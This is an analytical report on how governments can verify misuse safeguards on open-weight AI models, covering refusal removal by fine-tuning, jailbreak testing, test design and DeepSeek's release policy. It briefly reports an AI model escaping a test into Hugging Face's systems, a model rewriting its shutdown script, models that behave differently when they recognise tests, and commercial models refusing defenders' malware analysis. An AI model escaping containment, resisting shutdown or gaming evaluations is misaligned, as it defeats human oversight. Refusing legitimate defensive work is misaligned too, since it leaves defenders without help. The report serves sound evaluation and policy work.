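# What rival governments can verify about misuse safeguards on open AI models

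## Open models, their safeguards and what it means to verify them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has put its trained parameters, called weights, on the internet for anyone to download, run and change. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. The most capable models of any kind are American and closed, which means their developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. Both open and closed models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, so developers add misuse safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop people from using a model for serious harm.

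The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it and repair a safeguard that fails, but nobody can do this for an open model. If a government promises that the open models its companies release will resist misuse, a rival government has the unusual advantage of being able to download the models and test them. However, anyone else can download them too, and neither government can see what those people then do to their copies.

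### What a release contains

A language model consists mainly of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, defines parameters as values that a model learns from data and that determine how it processes an input. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of learning, the developer trains the model on enormous quantities of text, and the model acquires most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a new and usually far smaller dataset.

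A foreign tester who has a model's published weights still knows little about how the model was made. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. Few models are released this way. Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

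The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, described the benefits of open-weight models in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can run a model privately without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and build on it without fear that the developer will alter or retire it. An episode from the summer of 2026 shows why defenders also want such models. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models. Hugging Face first asked commercial American models to analyse the malicious code, but they refused to analyse some of it. The company then used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

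The same freedom makes a release permanent. When a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can patch the server, ban an account or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, people have copies on their own machines and can keep passing them on. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible for models with dangerous capabilities. National borders do little to contain the copies. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper wrote in The Wire China in June 2026 that China bans Hugging Face's website, yet 41 percent of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies.

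### Which safeguards travel with the download

Model-level safeguards are part of the weights, so every copy has them. System-level safeguards run around the model, on the developer's servers, and are not included when somebody downloads the model.

Refusal training is the most common model-level safeguard. The developer fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests, but AISI says anyone who has the weights can often easily reverse this. Tamper-resistant training tries to make safeguards survive such changes. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data, which leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. The effects of all three are passed on with the weights. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, people with the skill to fine-tune models can often undo tamper-resistance measures, filtering looks more robust, and the techniques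 for open models remain immature overall.

Server-side filters do not come with a downloaded model. They include classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and the power to shut a customer out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the ease of disabling such filters among the basic difficulties of open models. Whoever runs the model decides whether to run a filter with it, and also controls the other software around it. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face whom Hall interviewed, argues that safety depends more and more on this whole system, including the permissions an AI agent receives and whether it works in an isolated computing environment. A developer can recommend such arrangements to people who download its model but cannot enforce them.

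The difference affects how to read a government test. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the model, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own cloud servers. It did not test Z.ai's online service, which it warned might give different results. When CAISI tested the safeguards of American closed models, it used the public versions, with server-side safeguards active. These tests reasonably reflect what a would-be misuser would encounter in each case, but they don't show how well the American models would refuse harmful requests if their weights became available.

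Licence terms accompany copies of an open model, but only as a text file. A licence can forbid harmful uses and give the developer grounds to sue a company that ignores it, but it will do little to deter someone planning a crime. In the model database of the research group Epoch AI, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking carry use restrictions of some kind, while GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b carry none. Restricting use can also hurt a developer's reputation. The ten-point definition of open source that Mozilla reproduces rules out discrimination against "fields of endeavor", so a licence that bans a whole area of work cannot qualify.

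The last safeguard is to delay or withhold a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, which gives access where it is safe and defers it where it is not, and concludes that a model its developer cannot release safely "must not be released at all". While a model is withheld, outsiders have no copy to tamper with unless they steal one. This protection ends when the model is published.

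### Why fine-tuning removes refusals

Pre-training spreads knowledge of chemistry, biology and software through the whole model. Refusal training comes later and uses much less data. It teaches the model to decline certain requests but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Refusal is therefore a shallow change to the model, and a little further training toward different behavior can undo it.

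Researchers showed in 2023, mostly on Meta's Llama 2 models, that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues found that a few hostile examples degrade it, and that even harmless data can. Yang and colleagues needed roughly one hundred examples. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing power. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects these findings.

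In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depended on a simple pattern in a model's internal activity, and that suppressing the pattern stopped the model from refusing. Later work, which *Fool's Gold* (2026) reviews, found a more complicated structure in newer models, where refusal takes up several dimensions and divides into parts for different categories of harm. It also found that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the tendency to refuse it. This fits the thin-layer account, because someone can remove the refusal and leave the content behind it in place.

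Two papers from 2026 show that the problem persists. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that models a company adapts to its own field often refuse harmful requests substantially less than before. It proposes copying the original model's refusal pattern back into the adapted model's weights, without retraining. A refusal pattern separable enough to be restored this way is also separable enough to be removed. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defences. At least one kind worked on every model. Under the worst attack, all 21 scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and usefully a model answers harmful requests. The team counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge by at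 most a tenth, so the tampered models kept most of their competence. The 21 models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the leading open models are many times larger.

A government that finds an unsafe variant of a rival's model online has not shown that the developer did anything wrong, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A hospital or a software firm may have produced the variant by accident. Others make such variants on purpose, and the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes numerous open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

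### Who is competing, and how far behind open models are

How much the loss of safeguards matters depends on what the model can do. The main Chinese developers of open models are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). American developers include Google, OpenAI and Amazon. In August 2026, seven of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla figures cited by Hall. Neither government wants to stop the release of open models. Loke and Casper observe in The Wire China that the US AI Action Plan endorses them as a pillar of innovation, and that China has long put them at the centre of its industrial strategy.

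Analysts usually express how far open models trail the best closed models as a lag, meaning the time since a closed model first reached the open model's current score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made the most recent comparison on 3 December, using a common scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 337, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. Other bodies use their own tests, including Epoch AI, which publishes its results in *Open-weight models*.

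| Source | Date in 2026 | Open model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Overall | 93 days |
| Raschka | December | Amazon Ergo (US) | Overall | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 (China) | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 (China) | Overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 (China) | Cyber | about 4 months |
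| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 (China) | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Leading open models since January | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | Overall | about 8 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with closed models about two months old. CAISI used a different set of tests, including private benchmarks that developers cannot train on because the questions are secret, and estimated a lag of eight months. A lag measured in months can also understate the difference in ability when the leading models have just improved sharply. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July a joint British and American study gave Kimi K3 32.2 percent on cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models.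 All these figures use publicly available closed models for comparison, and Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Still, a lag of three to eight months is short. AISI treats it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities circulate without the same safeguards. It found that the cyber lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. The abilities already in circulation are considerable. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update, for about $1,000 per exploit.

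### Four measures of verification

Verification means gathering evidence about whether the other side keeps a commitment, without relying on its word. The government that checks is the verifier, and the government whose commitment it checks is the inspected state. Four quantities describe how good a check is.

If one check catches a given breach with probability *p*, then *n* independent checks catch it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Five independent checks that each have a 30 percent chance of catching a breach together have an 83 percent chance of catching it. The formula doesn't apply to five testers who use the same method, because they will miss the same things.

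The time verification takes matters for open models because people can copy a model as soon as it is published. Those copies cannot be recalled if a problem is found three months later, so the practical use of the finding is to influence the next release.

A check that sounds fairly accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when few models break the commitment. Suppose a country's developers release twenty models in a year and one of them breaks it. A check that catches 90 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 10 percent of compliant models will produce, on average, 0.9 correct accusations and 1.9 false ones, so about two in three accusations would be wrong. Each false accusation between rival governments would be a diplomatic incident.

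An inspector who sees training data, server logs or source code may also discover trade secrets, customers' data and security holes. A state may refuse a check for that reason even if it has kept its commitments.

The aims of verification conflict. A verifier that lowers its threshold for suspicion catches more breaches but also raises more false alarms, and one that demands more access learns more than the commitment requires. Open weights ease the second conflict because the model being tested is already public. Loke and Casper argue in The Wire China that researchers anywhere can therefore check an open model against a standard, without blind trust or special infrastructure between the two countries. Their argument applies to whatever is in the weights, but not to server-side filters or a developer's reasons for releasing a model when it did.

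### Why disproof is easier than proof

To claim that a safeguard is robust is to claim that it withstands every attack somebody might try. One successful attack is enough to refute this. Failed attacks can support the claim, but no number of them can prove it, and how much support they give depends on how the tester chose them.

If a tester draws harmful requests at random from a large collection and the model refuses all *n* of them, the 95 percent upper limit on its compliance rate, the share of harmful requests it answers, is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 refusals, the rate for requests of that kind is probably below 0.3 percent. But a real attacker searches for a request that works rather than drawing at random, and may need only one. For changes to the weights, testers cannot calculate even this limit, because there is no agreed collection of possible attacks to draw from. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's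 safeguards through prompts alone, and its report accordingly describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Developers of tamper-resistant models have often reported that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When outside teams attacked such safeguards, the most resistant one withstood only several hundred steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite. The developers may have tested honestly but run out of attacks they knew how to try.

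A claim that a safeguard has failed must also meet a standard of evidence, because some attacks damage a model so badly that it agrees to everything but can do very little. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on how much competence a model could lose, they got models that scored as harmful but might have been of no practical help to anyone. A verifier that wants to show a breach should therefore measure both the altered model's willingness to comply with harmful requests and its remaining ability to carry them out.

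A government can disprove a rival's claim that its safeguards withstand any attack with a single attack that others can repeat. The rival can test its safeguards for a year and still face the reasonable objection that it did not try hard enough, because no amount of testing can rule out every attack. A state that wants credit for its safeguards therefore has to make a narrower claim, that they hold against an attacker with a stated attack budget, which specifies the attacker's computing power, data, skill and number of attempts.

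## Turning a pledge into a claim that can be checked

Governments and companies made several promises about open models in 2026 but left out most of the details needed to check them. A verifier has to know which model a promise covers, what kind of attacker the model should withstand and what result would count as a failure.

### What governments have promised

The broadest promise comes from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States and China. In July 2026 it issued a statement on open-source AI that includes the phrase "strong security assurance". This could mean that a model refuses harmful requests, or only that the download contains no malicious code. A country could satisfy one reading and fail the other, and a tester would need different evidence for each.

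The United States and China also have a dialogue on AI, which ran from a summit in May 2026 through talks in September to a November meeting in Shenzhen. One proposal is that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents. This could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but compliance would be hard to check. A government that receives no notice cannot tell whether nothing happened, its rival kept quiet, or its rival never found out. The rival may well miss incidents involving open models, because people run them on their own machines. A country could also report every incident while its companies released models with no safeguards.

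Beijing supports open models, but China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns that open-sourcing a model spreads its flaws more widely, makes them harder to repair and helps criminals train "malicious models", according to tech360.tv. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* points to a system with stricter rules for some open models than others.

Beijing can already stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by other means, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* in Tech Policy Press. The article infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, which assumes they looked closely at the models beforehand. Even if they didn't, Beijing's power to block a release gives other governments some reason to hold it responsible for what Chinese companies publish.

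The US government's voluntary review of advanced models reportedly excludes open models. Google and OpenAI publish open models as well as closed ones, so a Chinese verifier would learn nothing from the review about the safeguards on the American models it can download.

### DeepSeek's release policy

The company DeepSeek made a much more detailed promise on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI.

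DeepSeek offers its models both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy requires separate approval for each, so a model that DeepSeek clears for its website does not automatically qualify for open release. This makes sense because DeepSeek's server-side filters protect only the hosted service.

To decide whether to publish the weights, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open model available and with the leading closed models that customers can reach online. It gives the model a separate grade in each risk area:

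- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open model. DeepSeek can publish it after a routine evaluation.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open model but trails the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must study how close it comes to certain red lines, meaning levels of risk that it should not cross, and must meet further conditions.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if the red-line study finds a safety margin, which the company records internally.

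*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, gives the fullest account of the L2 conditions. DeepSeek must take measures to reduce the risk, preferably ones that still work after release. It must test the model without server-side filters and consider releasing it in stages. The company's AI ethics committee must also approve the release.

The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the staff who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release.

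DeepSeek also promises to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with each release. In it, DeepSeek will state that it evaluated the model under the policy, list the risk areas the evaluation covered, summarize the results and give its reasons for releasing the model.

An outsider could check some of these clauses but not others:

| Clause | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden |
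|---|---|---|
| Separate approvals | Whether a model is hosted, downloadable or both | Whether DeepSeek made two separate decisions |
| Tiers L1 to L3 | How the model compares with the reference models | The tests and judgments behind DeepSeek's grade |
| Tests without server-side filters | How the published weights perform without them | Whether DeepSeek ran the tests before release |
| Safety margin for L3 | The abilities of the published model | The size of the margin and the reasoning behind it |
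| Ethics committee approval | Whether DeepSeek announces an approval | What the committee saw and how it decided |
| Independent evaluators | Very little | Who reports to whom, and who can overrule them |
| Model-card statement | Whether it appears, and whether others can reproduce its results | Results that DeepSeek left out |
| Licence terms covering the four risks | The text of the licence | Whether DeepSeek acts against violators |

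The clauses that are easiest to check do the least to prevent misuse. Anyone can read a licence on the day of release, for example. 程 reports that DeepSeek's licence and acceptable-use terms are supposed to cover the harms listed in the policy. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which prohibits no particular use, so it would need to add separate terms. A verifier could check for those terms in minutes, but would learn little about how easily a criminal could use the model.

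The tiers are more useful to a verifier because the reference models are available to everyone. A foreign institute could run its own tests and work out which tier a DeepSeek model belongs in. But it might reach a different answer in good faith, since DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits. CAISI's and DeepSeek's estimates of how far V4 Pro trails the best closed models already differ by about six months.

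The boundaries between the tiers also move, because the ceiling for L1 rises whenever another company publishes a stronger open model. A model that needed committee approval in March might need only a routine evaluation in September, even though its abilities had not changed. The policy therefore limits how far DeepSeek's models can exceed existing open models, but it doesn't cap their combined danger. L3 may also rarely apply, because the best open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by several months.

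DeepSeek's tests without filters address a weakness in relying on tests of a hosted service, where filters can change the results. ChinaTechNews reports that in a recent evaluation by the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without server-side filters and in 12 percent with them. That test concerned loss of control, but a claim about misuse would also need to specify whether the filters were on.

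DeepSeek's test, as ChinaTechNews describes it, removes the filters but leaves the model's refusal training in place, so it shows only how a downloaded model behaves before anyone fine-tunes it. Another part of DeepSeek's evaluation has the same limit, because it measures whether a model tends to use a dangerous ability, and fine-tuning can change that tendency.

It is also unclear whether the policy is still in force. On 4 December, a day after publication, the document disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Guancha relied on copies saved by social media users and reported no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be correcting the document or may have dropped it. A verifier needs to know which version of a promise is in force, and outsiders often struggle to tell a reasonable update from a retreat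 when a developer keeps no public record of its changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies this problem across the industry. It also scores every developer it assesses below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will tolerate, partly because their limits depend on words such as "severe" and "acceptable".

### The form of a checkable claim

A claim about an open model can avoid such words if it takes this form:

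> Model M, identified by the cryptographic hash of its file, scores no more than T on test D when a tester attacks it using attack classes A and budget B. The claim holds with a stated level of confidence.

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the file produces a different string, and with a good modern hash function, nobody has a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string. Two governments can therefore compare hashes to confirm that they tested the same model. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss a bad result by arguing that the tester used the wrong version. A large model usually comes in many files, so the claim should include a hash for each one, including the files that control how the software prepares a user's request. A hash could also show whether the text of a policy such as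 DeepSeek's has changed.

The claim must also specify whether it covers compressed versions. Developers often publish a copy that stores each number less precisely, so the model fits on cheaper hardware. This copy has a different hash from the original, although it may behave almost identically.

The attack classes A are the broad kinds of attack that the model should withstand. One class might be prompts designed to get around refusals, and another might be fine-tuning on harmful material. The claim should let testers choose the methods within each class. If it listed the exact methods, a developer could prepare for only those and leave the model open to close variants.

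The attack budget B determines how demanding the claim is. Computing power is easy to express in dollars or processor hours, and data can be counted in examples. Skill is harder to measure, although the claim could specify the team's size, experience and available time. Almost any model would pass with a very small budget, but an unlimited one would require protection against a well-funded intelligence agency, which no developer of an open model could honestly promise.

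Test D specifies the requests or tasks, and T is the highest acceptable score. D could measure how often a model complies with harmful requests or how well it performs a dangerous task. A test of compliance should also measure the quality of the answers.

The level of confidence matters because a test contains only a sample of possible requests. Suppose D contains 200 harmful requests, drawn at random from a much larger collection, and T is a compliance rate of 5 percent. If the model answers four or fewer, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its rate for the whole collection is below 5 percent. If it answers 16 or more, the tester can be equally confident that the rate is above 5 percent. If it answers between five and 15, the tester can't be that confident either way.

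In that example, results between 2.5 and 7.5 percent are inconclusive. With 2,000 requests, the range shrinks to roughly 4.2 to 5.8 percent. A bigger test reduces disputes but cannot eliminate them, so the two governments should agree in advance on what happens when a result falls within the inconclusive range. They could require the developer to prove that its model passes, or the accuser to prove that it fails.

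Testing many attacks also raises the risk of a false accusation. A model that complies with exactly 5 percent of requests under each of ten attacks just satisfies the claim. But if the tester draws a new set of 200 requests for each attack, there is a better than one-in-three chance that at least one attack will produce 16 or more compliant responses by luck. A careful tester would repeat any successful attack on fresh requests before making an accusation.

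### Rewriting two vague pledges

APEC's "strong security assurance" becomes easier to judge in this form. One version, with numbers chosen purely as an illustration, might be:

> Model M, with the published hash, answers no more than 5 percent of the harmful requests in test D after a team of three experienced engineers spends two weeks and $10,000 of computing power attacking it with prompts and fine-tuning. The result holds with 95 percent confidence.

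Written this way, the pledge would probably fail for every leading open model today, because refusals are cheap to remove. Governments could endorse the original phrase without confronting this problem. To make a promise they could keep, they would have to restrict it to attacks through prompts, sharply reduce the attacker's budget, or limit what the model can do once its refusals are gone.

Alibaba and Tencent have chosen to limit abilities. Guancha reports that both companies recently announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models, because of the risks of releasing weights. An outsider can't easily check a reduction, since it has no access to the model as it was before. A fixed comparison would solve this:

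> After a tester spends budget B fine-tuning model M for cyberattacks, M scores no higher on private benchmark D than the strongest open model available on 1 December 2026 scored after the same fine-tuning. The result holds with 95 percent confidence.

Here the limit T is another model's score. T has a fixed date so that it doesn't rise whenever someone publishes a more capable model, which is what happens to the ceiling for L1 in DeepSeek's policy. Refusals matter much less in this version because the tester can remove them before measuring what the model can do.

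The developer would have to give up more to meet this claim. The knowledge that helps an attacker find a flaw in a program also helps a defender repair it, so a model with weaker cyber abilities may be less useful to honest programmers. A state might accept that loss for a few dangerous skills but not for programming as a whole, and test D would have to reflect that choice.

### Whether altered copies count

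A pledge that a country's open models will "resist misuse" doesn't settle whether the altered copies that strangers publish count as breaches.

A developer can keep a pledge that covers only the original model file, and bars testers from altering it, even if anyone could remove the safeguards in an afternoon. If the pledge covers every copy, no country could keep it, because one hobbyist abroad could put the country in breach by removing the safeguards from a copy. A hostile government could do the same and post the altered copy anonymously.

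The checkable form avoids this dilemma because it is about how well the original file resists attack. Testers download that file, alter their own copies within the agreed budget and measure the results. A stranger's altered copy is not in itself a breach, but it may show testers where to look. They would need to establish that it came from model M, which they can often do by comparing the weights, and that somebody could have made it within budget B. The most convincing way to show the second point is to make a similar copy within the budget, after which the stranger's identity and motives no longer matter.

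The claim should cover every version that the developer or anyone acting on its behalf publishes, including altered copies. Otherwise a company could publish a well-protected model and have a subsidiary or contractor release an unprotected version the next day. Even so, a verifier might struggle to prove that an anonymous account belonged to a contractor.

A government could also promise to regulate people who alter models within its borders. The legal publication Just Security expects China to hold companies that modify open-source models for commercial use to stricter legal standards. Such rules could work against an identifiable business but would do little about an anonymous user in another country. A rival government would also find it much harder to observe enforcement than to test a model, so it would be better to keep this promise separate from claims about the weights.

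### Why rivals might start with open models

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that open weights make this kind of checking unusually easy between rivals. A foreign government can test a closed model only if the developer gives it access, and it has to trust that the model behind the service is the one the developer describes. The developer of an open model cannot refuse the test, watch it or change the model partway through.

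This also makes disagreements easier to settle. If American testers report that a Chinese model fails, Chinese testers can examine a file with the same hash, and so can researchers in Singapore or Britain. Few other agreements between the two countries would be so easy to check, which is a good reason to begin with these claims even though they would cover only part of the risk.

Loke and Casper also warn that governments may use safety standards against each other. A standard that applied only to open models would mainly affect Chinese companies, which make most of the leading ones, and would not cover the strongest American models. A government could also choose the test or set the limit so that its own companies' models narrowly passed and its rival's narrowly failed. It could then present a trade restriction as a safety measure.

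China has its own reasons to shape the rules. The Jamestown Foundation cites Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor who argues that countries offered powerful open models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang considers this more persuasive than exporting rules without the models. American officials who read such arguments could reasonably distrust a Chinese proposal for a shared standard, just as Chinese officials could distrust an American one.

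A precise claim can make this kind of bias easier to spot. Once the governments have written down the attack budget, the test and the limit, either can apply them to the other's models. If China proposes a limit for GLM, the United States can ask how Qwen and Kimi would score, and China can ask the same about Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The governments should agree on the limit before either sees the results, because afterwards each will know which limits favor its own companies.

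## Testing the released weights as they ship

A rival government's first check needs no treaty or help from the developer. Its testers download the published model, run it unaltered, send it harmful requests and grade the answers. The fullest public example is the American assessment of GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026). Z.ai released the weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. That is fast for a government, but anyone could download the weights for a month before the results were published.

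### Getting the right files

The check cannot begin until the weights are public, which may be some time after the model's launch. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and released the weights later, according to NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 between those dates and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Anyone making a claim about the released weights would need to repeat the test on them.

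CAISI downloaded the GLM-5.2 weights from Hugging Face. Its report identifies the model by name, release date and numerical format, but gives no file hashes. Calculating them takes little time, so a verifier has no good reason to leave them out.

The format matters because GLM-5.2 comes in a 16-bit version (FP16) and a compressed 8-bit version (FP8) that needs about half the memory. The American testers used FP8 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. That was a sensible way to test what most people get, but it left the 16-bit version untested. Z.ai could object that if compression removed some refusals, that is no evidence against the original. A tester could check whether it did by sending the harmful requests to both versions.

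### Running the model without the developer

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers with the settings that Z.ai recommends. These include the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request) and the maximum amount of reasoning before each answer.

Z.ai therefore never saw the private test questions and could not treat a government tester differently from an ordinary user.

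A model may behave differently if a request looks like a test, even when it runs on the tester's own servers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to report any sign that a model has recognised a test. It warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China.

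### Ruling out a faulty set-up

A tester who hosts a model can make it perform worse without noticing. The network's guide lists causes including the choice of compression, bugs in the software that runs the model and errors in the template that formats conversations. It recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference.

A fault in a safeguard test could make a model look safer or less safe than it is. If the model produces garbled text, a grader will probably mark the answer as harmless. Other faults might weaken refusals that work in normal use, which would lead to a false accusation.

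To guard against such faults, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The matching scores also indicated that compression had not significantly reduced the model's performance. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI had reproduced only the GPQA-Diamond score. Small details of the set-up can affect results. In the July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplies.

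Matching scores in science and mathematics are good evidence that the model is running properly, but only indirect evidence about its refusals. Z.ai published no results for its safeguards, so the testers had nothing to compare their own with. If a developer published its refusal rates and a sample of the requests, a rival could also check whether its copy of the model refuses at similar rates. The summaries DeepSeek has promised to publish might eventually include such figures.

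### Sending harmful requests

CAISI used a private set of 30 cyber requests, which cover planning attacks, developing exploits and malicious code, sabotage, and evading common defences. Many security tasks have innocent uses, so the testers gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. Each request is a single message with no follow-up.

The testers first sent the requests as written. They then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and reported the result for the jailbreak that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with or without a jailbreak.

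With 30 jailbreaks, luck can easily make the best one look more effective than it is. If each has a true success rate of 5 percent and the results are independent, there is about an 85 percent chance that at least one will succeed on four or more of the 30 requests, an apparent rate of at least 13 percent. In a separate test of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, CAISI avoided this problem by choosing the best attack on one set of tasks and measuring it on another. CAISI doesn't mention such a split in its description of the cyber set.

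But the same figure can understate the danger, since an attacker may care about only one request and can try all 30 jailbreaks on it. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of working, at least one would work 79 percent of the time. Jailbreaks probably tend to fail on the same requests, so the actual chance would be lower. A tester could measure it directly and report the share of requests the model answered under at least one jailbreak.

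GLM-5.2 behaved quite differently when CAISI gave it work to carry out, and did not refuse once. For this safeguard test, CAISI chose ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test developed at Carnegie Mellon University from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In each task, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter blocked it.

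CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyberattacks when a request is not openly malicious. This would not necessarily break a pledge. Security researchers also build exploits, often to find out how serious a flaw is, and a model that refused all such work would be less useful to them. But a criminal can easily leave out the malicious purpose. Under a pledge to refuse "malicious requests", GLM-5.2 could do well on the 30 questions and still build exploits for anyone who hid their intent. A pledge that names the tasks a model must refuse would be harder to satisfy this way, but it would also deny honest users more help.

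The third test was a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered them much more often than the American models did, and in more detail. It did better than the other Chinese models tested, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

The American models in these safeguard tests were closed versions of Claude Opus and GPT, protected by server-side filters. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma would make a fairer comparison, because people can download and run them, as they can GLM-5.2.

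### Grading the answers

CAISI measured compliance and useful detail separately. AI graders decided whether each response fully complied with the request. To measure detail, the testers listed relevant keywords for each question and calculated what share appeared in the response.

The second measure showed that the best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's responses to the cyber requests less detailed, and that jailbreaks often did the same in biology. A tester who counted only compliant answers might have reported a vague reply as a serious failure.

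Keywords are still a rough measure, because an answer can contain all the expected terms and be wrong. CAISI states that its biology test assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy. A government would need specialists to judge accuracy, and the answer key they wrote would be dangerous to publish.

Grading mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an AI grader wrongly marks 2 percent of refusals as compliant. If a model refuses 299 requests in a row, the grader will report about six failures that never happened. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing AI graders with human judgments on a representative sample. Before accusing a rival, a verifier should also have people read every answer the grader marked as compliant, which won't take long if the model really does refuse almost everything.

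### How much 30 requests can prove

Even a perfect score on 30 requests would leave a lot of doubt. If a model's true compliance rate is *p*, the chance that it refuses *n* independent, representative requests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 30 requests, the limit is 9.5 percent, because a model that answers that share of such requests still has a 5 percent chance of refusing all 30. The 3/*n* rule approximates this limit as 10 percent.

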